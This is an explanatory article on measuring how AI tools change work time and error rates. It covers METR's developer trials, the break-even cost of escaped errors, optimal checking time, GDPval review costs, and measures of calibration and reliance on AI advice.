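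### METR's study of experienced programmers

The best-known study of decision time is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, mature software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI for each job. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the jobs were defined before the random assignment, the developers could not appear more productive by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

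The measured time for each job covered the developer's work, including changes made after a colleague reviewed the code, but not the colleague's time. Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

| Source | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning researchers' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
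| Measured | +19% |

The developers could predict fairly well which jobs would take longer. Their forecasts for individual jobs had a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But even after weeks of using AI, they were wrong about whether it sped them up or slowed them down.

The developers timed themselves, but for a subset of jobs the researchers could compare the developers' figures with screen recordings. The slowdown was 24% by the self-reported times and 25% by the length of the recordings, so misreported times don't explain the slowdown.

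Unfinished work doesn't seem to explain the slowdown either. The developers left seven no-AI jobs and six AI jobs unfinished, and those who finished every job were still 21% slower with AI. The slowdown also didn't shrink when Becker and colleagues excluded up to the first eight AI jobs each developer did. The one developer with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that long practice helps. But a second developer later reported having had over 100 hours' experience, and including that person's jobs reduced the apparent gain to roughly zero.

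In the recordings, developers using AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. If they had not had to wait and nothing else had changed, they would still have been about 14% slower than without AI, so a faster model alone would not have eliminated the slowdown. The researchers think the AI had little to add because the developers knew their projects deeply and the projects were large. They do not claim that the result applies to newcomers or small projects.

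Lijo, an independent researcher, reproduced METR's figure from its public data in October 2026 and then tried a different average. By chance, the jobs on which AI was allowed were somewhat longer, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI compared with 106 for the others. The simple ratio of average times, a 34% slowdown, therefore exaggerates the effect. Becker and colleagues had corrected for this by including the forecasts in a regression on the logarithm of time:

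log(time) = *α* + *β* × (1 if AI was allowed, otherwise 0) + *δ* × log(forecast without AI)

The percentage change in time is *e*<sup>*β*</sup> − 1, which gives a geometric mean slowdown of 19%. The ratio of the ordinary means, with the same correction, gives 24%. Most of the gap is because times were more spread out when AI was allowed, and a few very long jobs raise an ordinary mean more than a geometric one. So AI made the typical job 19% longer and added 24% to total hours.

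The re-analysis also shows that 16 developers are too few for a precise estimate. With a statistical method designed for small numbers of participants, the interval around the 19% runs from −0.2% to 41.6%, which just includes no effect. Because each job was done only once, the data are compatible with AI having shortened anywhere from 3% to 82% of the jobs. Lijo's paper is a single-author preprint, but anyone can check its calculations against METR's data.

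### What happened when METR tried again

The 19% figure applies to tools from early 2025, and most of the tasks date from February and March of that year. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judge this experiment an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a slowdown.

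The main problem was selection bias in both developers and tasks. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Each such task would have shown a 90% time saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

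Some developers who did submit tasks didn't finish all the ones they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they tended to abandon the longest tasks, the remaining times without AI are too short. Times with AI were also hard to measure when developers used agents, because they worked on something else while an agent ran and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

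METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the time saved. This is reasonable given the selection, but timing several agents at once is difficult and could bias the result in either direction. The result also depends on the choice of average. For the returning developers, Lijo calculates a 25% saving from the ratio of the means, while METR calculates 18% using logarithms.

One way around the refusals is to give every participant AI. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all tried to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of "active human time". Those with Fable 5 reached the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. A fixed task also stops participants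 from choosing work to suit the tool. But because the pilot had no unaided group, it can't show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

### Why people's estimates cannot replace the clock

As fewer people agree to work without AI, researchers may turn to asking them how much time it saves. The reported speedup can exceed the increase in the value of their work, because people also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days, even though the dashboard adds little value. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of the increase in their work's value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

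The tools had improved a great deal since METR's first trial, so some of these workers may really have been three times as fast. Nobody timed them, so the survey results aren't enough to confirm this. METR's staff, who knew about the gap between estimated and measured savings in 2025, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on much simpler work. Its three preregistered studies had 2,691 participants in total and used 24 tasks that take under five minutes, such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or summarising a short text. In the second study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take alone and with help. The researchers randomly told them that the help would come from either an AI or another participant. Another 1,001 people were randomly assigned to do the tasks alone or with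 GPT-4o while a hidden timer ran.

| Condition | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their unaided time well but expected the AI to take half as long as it did. The measured time saving was not statistically significant, and on the easier half of the tasks AI users were 10 seconds slower (70.2 seconds compared with 60.2). Participants apparently overlooked the time needed to write the prompt. This averaged 48.7 seconds, more than half of the total, even though they copied 41% of prompts straight from the instructions.

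The design may even have favoured the AI group slightly, because people working alone could not copy and paste, which must have slowed them when rewriting a text. But everyone in the AI group had to use the chatbot at least once, even for sums they would have done in their heads. In the first study, where people could choose whether to use AI, those who used it were still not significantly faster, although they may have differed from the others in other ways. AI may still save time on tasks that take an hour, where writing a prompt takes up a much smaller share of the time.

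People still believed that AI saved them time after they had used it. In the third study, people who had just done two tasks with AI were less likely than those who had worked alone to agree that the next, easy tasks were faster without it. They also chose AI for 44.5% of those tasks, compared with 27.7% among those who had worked alone. METR's developers also still believed AI had saved them time after they had finished their tasks.

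A firm can't correct such estimates of time saved by subtracting a standard amount. METR's developers were wrong by about 40 percentage points, but that figure comes from 16 people using old tools, and there is no reason to expect the same error from lawyers using new ones. Those developers could, however, accurately report how many minutes each job took. A saving is harder to judge because it is the difference between two times, and a person who has done a job once has experienced only one of them. A firm without recording software could therefore still get a usable measurement by randomly choosing which leases its lawyers summarise with the model and having them write down how many minutes every lease takes.

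## Weighing time saved against errors missed

Suppose the firm's records show that one lawyer spends thirty minutes on each assisted lease summary and a colleague spends six. Both use the same prompt and get a draft in a minute. The first lawyer checks the draft against the lease and corrects the notice period, while the second skims hers for two minutes and sends it to the director. The second lawyer is five times as fast, but if the notice period in her draft was also wrong, someone else will have to deal with the error later, and that may take longer than the twenty-four minutes she saved.

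To compare assisted and unaided work fairly, the firm has to measure the errors left in finished summaries as well as the time spent. An auditor who doesn't know how each summary was produced should check both kinds, because lawyers also make mistakes without a model. If 5% of assisted summaries and 2% of unaided ones contain an error that matters, using the model leads to three more summaries with such errors per hundred.

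### The break-even cost of an error

If the model saves time without adding errors, the firm should use it, and if it costs time without removing any, the firm should not. In the remaining cases the firm has to decide how many minutes an error is worth. Lijo proposes reporting the price at which the decision changes:

break-even cost of an error = time saved per task / additional escaped errors per task

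If using the model saves 18 minutes per lease but lets through three more errors per hundred leases, the firm saves 1,800 minutes over a hundred leases and has three more errors to deal with. It saves time overall if those errors take less than 1,800 / 3 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, each to deal with on average. A misspelt street name takes a few minutes, but a missed restoration clause could easily take more than ten hours. The calculation requires the difference in average minutes per lease, not the percentage effect on a typical task.

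A tool that slows people down but prevents errors is worth using if preventing an error is worth more than the break-even figure. In the experiment on reporting illegal posts, people took about half a minute longer when they saw arguments instead of one suggestion. The arguments raised their accuracy by 28 percentage points when the AI's help was wrong and lowered it by 4.7 points when the help was sound. If the help were wrong in a fifth of cases, the arguments would prevent about 1.8 errors per hundred reports, and they would be worth the delay if preventing an error were worth more than about half an hour of a person's time. If the help were wrong in fewer than about one case in seven, the arguments would increase both errors and time. These figures are rough, because the times are medians from cases with sound help and the 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant.

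Health economists use the same kind of ratio to compare a treatment's extra cost with the extra health it produces. A researcher can report the ratio without deciding what an error costs, and each firm can compare it with its own costs. But the ratio becomes very uncertain when there are few additional errors. If the three extra errors per hundred had a confidence interval from one to five, the break-even point could be anywhere from 360 to 1,800 minutes saved per extra error. By the usual formula, a study needs nearly 600 leases in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 2% to 5%. Most studies of decision time are much smaller.

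### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment in which the extra errors are easy to see. It randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with that version and a short course on prompting.

About half of the consultants developed ideas for a new shoe through 18 small tasks. Those with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, completed 12% more of the tasks and produced better work, so there was no trade-off between speed and quality. The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands its chief executive should invest in. The spreadsheet they received looked sufficient, but details in interviews with company insiders changed the answer. Lijo calculated the break-even costs for this task.

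| Group | Correct | Average time | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes | about 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and prompting course | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes | about 47 minutes |

The consultants who took the course saved 11.5 minutes each but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often, so they saved about 47 minutes for each additional wrong recommendation (11.5 / 0.245). Using GPT-4 on this task was therefore worthwhile only if somebody could find and undo a wrong recommendation in less than 47 minutes, which is not much longer than the whole task took without AI. The figure could be anywhere from 33 to 83 minutes after allowing for chance variation in the number of errors, but not in the time saved. Even 83 minutes is very little time to find and undo bad advice on where a company should invest.

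The true trade-off may be worse, because the formula counts an error as equally harmful whoever makes it. Graders who had not been told the right answer rated the recommendations for coherence and persuasiveness, and gave higher ratings to consultants who had used GPT-4, including those whose recommendation was wrong. A client would probably take longer to notice that a recommendation is wrong if it is well argued.

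However, the result is weak evidence of how often consultants go wrong with AI in general. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in his newsletter One Useful Thing that the team deliberately chose a task where the AI's blind spots would lead it to give a wrong but convincing answer. Suppose a firm's consultants saved 11.5 minutes on every task, but only one task in ten was of this kind and the AI caused no extra errors on the others. The break-even point would then be about 470 minutes lost per extra error. To use this figure, a firm has to know how common such tasks are in its own work, and newer models may no longer fail on the one the team chose.

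### How long to check

The break-even cost shows whether a way of working was worth it, but not how long the lawyer should have spent checking. Lijo's October 2026 preprint derives an answer from search theory, which B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. A lookout scanning the sea with no idea where the target is has the same chance of spotting it in each minute that it remains unseen. If a lawyer looks for an error in the same way, her chance of finding it within *V* minutes is:

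1 − *e*<sup>−*V*/*κ*</sup>

Here *κ* is the average time she takes to find an error when there is one. If *κ* is five minutes, she has a 63% chance of finding the error in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, so each additional minute adds less to that chance than the one before.

Suppose an error takes *R* minutes to repair if she finds it and costs *c* minutes later if she doesn't. (This *c* is a cost, not the criterion in signal detection theory.) With an error rate of *q*, the time she should expect each draft to cost, apart from prompting and waiting, is:

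*V* + *q*[*R*(1 − *e*<sup>−*V*/*κ*</sup>) + *c* *e*<sup>−*V*/*κ*</sup>] = *V* + *qR* + *q*(*c* − *R*)*e*<sup>−*V*/*κ*</sup>

Another minute of checking adds one minute to the first term and takes *q*(*c* − *R*)*e*<sup>−*V*/*κ*</sup>/*κ* minutes off the last. She should keep checking until that saving has fallen to one minute. Solving for *V* gives the best checking time:

*V*\* = *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*)

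After that much checking, the share of drafts that still contain an error is *q* *e*<sup>−*V*\*/*κ*</sup>, which equals *q*† and so doesn't depend on the initial error rate *q*. If *q* is already below *q*†, even the first minute of checking isn't worth her time, so she should send the draft out unchecked.

With Lijo's example values of *κ* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, the threshold *q*† is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

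| Share of drafts with an error | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% saves the lawyer about 3.5 minutes of checking and half a minute of repairs, but the same number of errors reaches the director. Until the drafts are good enough to send out unchecked, a better language model speeds up her work but doesn't make it more accurate.

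As in the signal detection example, the catch rate falls steeply even though this lawyer is never careless, so a lower catch rate with a better model is not enough to show complacency.

Making errors easier to find does more good than making them rarer. Suppose the firm adds a link from each statement in the summary to the relevant clause of the lease, and this halves *κ* to 2.5 minutes. With an error rate of 10%, the best checking time falls by 4.4 minutes and the escape rate halves to 0.42%.

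Trusting the drafts too much loses more time than trusting them too little. If 10% of them contain an error but the lawyer believes that only 1% do, she will check each for less than a minute, and 8.5% of the drafts will go out with errors. She will appear to save about 12 minutes per draft, but after counting the additional errors, the firm will lose 33.5 minutes per draft. If she instead overestimated the error rate tenfold, the firm would lose only about seven minutes per draft. Showing that drafts no longer need checking also takes a long time. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, the firm would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

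### Where the result fails

Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that a repaired draft is sound, and that the reviewer never mistakes a sound passage for an error. A summary of a long lease can easily contain three errors, and lawyers sometimes spoil sound drafts.

The lawyer must also know the error rate and try to minimise the total time lost, including other people's. Suppose an escaped error wastes 600 minutes of the firm's time but only 60 of the lawyer's own. Her threshold is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, so when 10% of the drafts contain an error she has no reason to check any of them. The escape rate would then be 10%, almost twelve times the rate that is best for the firm.

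This leaves two explanations for the consultants' errors. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have judged correctly that a mistake in an experiment would have little effect on them, although their results did count slightly towards their bonuses. Lijo notes that the published data can't distinguish between these explanations, but that an experiment could by varying the stakes or telling participants how often the AI was wrong.

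The most doubtful assumption is that each minute of checking is equally likely to reveal an error that is still there. A lawyer who has compared every line of a summary with the lease has nothing left to check, and some errors may be impossible for her to find, such as the omission of an amendment she has never seen. If a fifth of all errors were impossible to find, the escape rate would be 2.85% when 10% of drafts are faulty and 1.85% when 5% are, so a better language model would improve the finished work. Lijo tried two other detection curves and found that the escape rate was no longer constant, but workers who trusted the drafts too much were still never slower or more accurate than those who judged them correctly.

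The calculation also assumes that the lawyer decides in advance how long to check and keeps going even after she finds an error. If she instead stops at the first error, the escape rate is 0.60% when 30% of drafts are faulty and 0.84% when 2% are. Better drafts then lead to slightly more escaped errors, because she is more likely to stop early when there is more to find.

Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers rather than people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs that each gave nine figures from company accounts, and some briefs contained one planted error. Its instructions counted each look at the accounts as three minutes and each escaped error as ten hours. When it had the true error rate, it checked more figures as that rate rose, but 96% of its reviews covered either none or all nine, whereas the theory predicts a gradual increase. Checking all nine always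 revealed the error, so the experiment could not test whether the escape rate stays constant.

When the instructions said that 3% of the drafts were faulty but 30% actually were, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer figures on average. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Warning it not to rely on claims about the drafts' track record made no clear difference. These results fit the prediction about excessive trust, but an AI following a trade-off written in its instructions is weak evidence of how a lawyer with a deadline would behave.

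### Review time in GDPval

Time spent checking also limits how much faster a model can make the work, as the GDPval figures in the previous section showed. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, calculated the effect of review for four OpenAI models, using 220 professional tasks. They assumed that an expert reviews the model's output and does the task from scratch unless the output is better than an expert's own work. If *w* is the share of outputs that are better, the average time is:

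model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × expert's time

Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's output. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the expert kept asking for new outputs until one was good enough.

| Model | Output better than expert's | Speed-up, model's time only | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries |
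|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o produced its outputs fastest but would have slowed the experts down. Because review takes 27% as long as the task, a single try saves time only if the output is good enough in more than about 27% of cases. The figures for repeated tries are probably too high in one respect, because they are based on the same chance of success for every attempt, whereas a model is probably less likely to succeed at a task it has already failed. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that experts would also improve their prompts and get faster at reviewing.

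Redoing every output that fails to beat an expert's is a strict rule, so Lijo treats the resulting speedup of 1.12 as the lower limit for GPT-5 with one try. The upper limit is 3.56, which assumes that no output needs repair. A more capable model could not raise this limit much. Even if it produced its output instantly, the speedup could not exceed expert time divided by review time (404/109, or about 3.7) unless review became faster.

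Other experts rated how severe GPT-5's failures were, which helps narrow the range. They rated only about 29% of the outputs that lost to the human version as bad or catastrophic, and most often judged the rest acceptable but weaker. If experts redid only the bad and catastrophic outputs, which make up at most 18% of all outputs, the speed-up would be about 2.2.

These figures depend on how the researchers measured time. The experts reported the 404 minutes themselves, and other professionals checked their reports. The 109 minutes come from software that timed graders as they compared two or more pieces of work and justified their ranking. Checking a single draft might take less time, though someone who has to sign the result might take longer.

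The calculation also assumes that the expert recognises every bad output, so it can't be used to estimate how many errors reviewers would miss. If experts did catch every bad output, skipping review would save about 180 minutes per task but let through up to 18 bad outputs per hundred. The time saved would equal the time lost if each bad output wasted about 17 hours on average. That seems like a lot for most office documents, but about 3% of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, and a few of these could raise the average loss well above 17 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

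### Highlighting possible errors

If finding errors takes most of a reviewer's time, software that points to likely errors could improve both speed and accuracy. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024) reports a test of this idea by researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. The participants were 140 research professionals at Accenture, according to a commentary by one of the researchers, the firm's chief responsible AI officer (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*).

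Each participant had 70 hours to submit two executive summaries of company profiles, a task that normally takes one to two hours without AI. They received ChatGPT's text and the prompts behind it, and could use as much of the text as they wanted. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions. The first had no highlighting. The second marked possibly untrue statements in orange and listed missing information in blue below the text. The third added purple for text that matched the prompt and reliable sources.

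| Version | Omissions detected | Time compared with no highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 17% | – |
| Possible errors and omissions | 54% | no significant difference |
| Errors, omissions and matching text | 48% | 43% longer on the first task, 61% on the second |

Participants without highlighting also missed more errors in the text, 31% more on the first task and 10% more on the second. The purple marks seem to have been a mistake, since people who saw them took much longer and found no more omissions than people who saw only the warnings.

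The warnings alone look like a clear improvement, but the evidence on time is weak. With about 47 people in each group, the study could have missed a substantial delay, and the article doesn't report the size of the difference or a confidence interval. It also omits the average minutes and the number of errors left in each summary, so readers can't calculate the break-even point between time saved and errors missed.

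The highlights were also probably more accurate than a real tool's would be. Participants believed they were seeing a tool Accenture might develop, but people had helped to prepare the marks. Real software would miss some errors and flag some correct text. The researchers deliberately left some errors unmarked, but MIT Sloan Management Review does not report separately how many of the unmarked errors participants caught. That figure matters because people may assume unmarked text is safe, as participants in the prescribing experiment apparently did when the software raised no alert.

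Participants detected only about half of the omissions, even with missing information listed below the text. Their finished summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text. Pointing out an error saves the reviewer time finding it, but they still have to read the warning, decide whether it is right and make the change.

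## Measuring calibration and reliance

A lawyer's belief about how reliable the model is affects how long she checks a draft and whether she acts on a warning about it. In the checking-time example, a lawyer who trusted the drafts too much barely checked them and missed most of the errors. Researchers study such beliefs by asking people how confident they are. They study reliance, a behaviour, by recording when people follow or overrule the model.

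### Three kinds of calibration

Studies of calibration differ in whose confidence they measure and what that confidence is about.

*Model calibration* compares the model's confidence with its accuracy. *Answer calibration* compares a person's confidence in her finished work with how often that work is right. *Trust calibration* compares a person's estimate of the model's accuracy with its actual accuracy.

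A lawyer can have good trust calibration but poor answer calibration. Suppose she knows that 10% of the drafts contain an error, but thinks she catches every error when she catches only 70%. She will be certain of all her finished summaries, although 3% of them are wrong. She may also know the overall error rate without being able to tell which drafts are faulty.

Users can misjudge even a well-calibrated model, because a chatbot normally answers in prose, without giving a probability. They have to infer its reliability from the wording or from its earlier answers. According to MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people*, people form beliefs about what a model can do much as they do about other people. For example, they expect a friend who is fussy about grammar to write good sentences too. A lawyer who has seen a model explain a difficult point of property law may similarly assume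 that it can copy a date correctly, but models can fail at easy tasks after succeeding at hard ones.

### Scoring confidence

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. If *p* is the confidence in an answer, and *o* is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then for *N* answers:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The expected calibration error (ECE) requires sorting the answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

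ECE = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

In a hypothetical example, two models each summarise the same ten leases and get seven right. Model A gives every summary 70% confidence. Model B gives 90% to six summaries, all of them right, and 40% to the other four, one of which is right. Model B's ECE is 0.6 × |0.90 − 1.00| + 0.4 × |0.40 − 0.25| = 0.12, and its Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.09.

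| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.12 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a lawyer choose which summaries to check. With model B, a lawyer who checked only the four low-confidence summaries would have looked at all three faulty ones. The last row gives the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers call this ability discrimination. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model B has the better Brier score because that score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

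ECE also counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally, so a study that reports only ECE does not show whether users trust the model too much or too little.

Real models discriminate less well than model B. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on factual questions and finds that AUC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. In one example from the paper, a model has to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Showing users the model's confidence would help them decide what to check, but many errors would still carry high confidence.

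### What users think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with users' confidence in the same answers. The study appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in January 2025, according to the lead author's university (UC Irvine, 2025).

The two main experiments had 301 participants, all recruited online in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants never saw the models' confidence. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For the trivia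 questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

In the first experiment, participants read the models' default explanations. In the second, the explanations stated that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and came in three lengths. The researchers then selected the responses for which this wording matched the model's confidence, to estimate what would happen if models expressed their confidence accurately.

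| Model | ECE, model | ECE, users, default | ECE, users, matched | AUC, model | AUC, users, default | AUC, users, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The difference in discrimination is the clearest result. With default explanations, users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' own confidence separated them fairly well. The difference in calibration was small for GPT-4o but large for the two models that answered multiple-choice questions. Users overestimated the accuracy of those two models.

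The choice of questions may exaggerate users' overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from every level of model confidence, so more of them were hard than usual. GPT-3.5 got 55% of the selected questions right but 63% of the full set, and GPT-4o got 63% of the selected questions right but 85% of a larger sample. A user with an accurate idea of either model's usual performance would therefore have seemed overconfident. But this can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2 did about equally well on both sets (50% and 51%) and its users had the largest calibration error.

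People also trusted longer explanations more. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest versions had about nine words and gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. The extra text did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones: their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at telling them apart.

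Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more confident than they should. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. Once a model has given an answer, it may also tend to produce text that supports it. The experiment may have added to the problem, because the prompt included the model's answer and asked the model to explain it, which encourages a one-sided explanation.

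Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved both measures for all three models. However, no participant used a model whose wording was consistently accurate. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same responses, which probably made the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be in practice. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the default, with an ECE of 0.20 and an AUC of 0.65.

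Better calibration did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's answer. They were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 45% with PaLM 2, slightly less often than the models alone. When they chose a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped them recognise doubtful answers, but they did not know enough to find the right ones. A lawyer with the lease in front of her would probably benefit more, because she can look up the right answer.

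### Answering before and after the advice

People's stated trust in an AI system is a weak guide to how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated trust had a correlation of 0.43 with how often they agreed with the system's advice, so it accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. Participants who used the underlying evidence more tended to trust the system less, and one said they had checked its claims because they didn't trust it.

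Researchers could simply count how often people agree with right and wrong advice. But someone who agrees with right advice may have known the answer anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore adopted a design from psychological research on advice between people. The participant answers alone, sees the model's advice, and answers again. Two measures then describe what happened when the first answer and the advice differed:

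relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switched to the right answer / cases where only the model was right at first

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept the right answer / cases where only the person was right at first

Suppose a person answers 100 questions in this way.

| Before the person revises the answer | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 |
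| Only the model right | 30 | 18 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 72 |

Her RAIR is 18/30, or 0.6, and her RSR is 4/10, or 0.4. Her final accuracy is 72%, compared with 60% for her first answers and 80% for the model. The advice helped her, but there is no complementarity, because the model alone is more accurate.

The calculation assumes that she never changes an answer that matches the model's. If she abandoned two of the 50 right answers that matched, her accuracy would fall to 70% while both reliance scores stayed the same. If she and the model were both wrong but she then found the right answer, her accuracy would rise without affecting either score. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out because they don't consider them reliance on either the model or oneself.

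In this example, a RAIR of 0.6 and an RSR of 0.4 show no skill at judging advice. In the 40 cases where either she or the model is right, but not both, she switches to the model's answer 60% of the time when it is right (18 of 30) and 60% of the time when it is wrong (6 of 10). Whenever RAIR and RSR add up to 1, a person switches equally often whether the model is right or wrong. She gains from the advice only because the model is right in 30 of those 40 cases. If she always followed it, she would score 80%.

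To beat the model, she has to keep more right answers of her own than she rejects of the model's:

RSR × (cases only the person got right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases only the model got right)

Here she keeps four and rejects 12, which accounts for the eight-point difference between her and the model. Schemmer and colleagues treat this as the condition for complementarity, but it covers only the comparison with the model. A person who starts out better than the model must also gain more from switching than she loses. In the example, she gains 18 right answers by switching and loses six.

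The usual alternative is to show the advice together with the question. This is quicker and closer to how people use most tools, but the researcher never learns what each person would have answered alone. If our participant gave the same final answers under this design, the researcher would report that she followed 85% of the right advice (68 of 80 cases) and corrected 20% of the wrong advice (4 of 20). These percentages are not comparable with RAIR and RSR, because the first includes the 50 cases in which she needed no advice and the second includes ten in which she would have been wrong without advice.

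Asking people for an answer before they see advice can change the result. Schemmer and colleagues note that people who have already thought about a question may be better at rejecting wrong advice, but may also keep their first answer when the advice is right. The researchers suggest that this problem could be avoided by predicting people's first answers from the answers of others who worked without advice, although prediction errors would affect the reliance scores.

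### What explanations do to reliance

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI, a conventional text classifier, was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers selected 16 reviews for each participant so that half of the advice was wrong. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

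| Group | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% |
| Advice and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% |

The first group switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of the cases where only the AI was right and in 28.1% of those where only the participant was right, so their RSR was high mostly because they were reluctant to change their minds. The researchers instead interpret it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With the highlighting, the figures were 38.9% and 30.6%, which suggests slightly better judgement. But the evidence for the increase in RAIR is borderline (*p* = 0.05), and the data are compatible with a fall in RSR of up to about 10 percentage points. Participants who trusted the AI more accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong.

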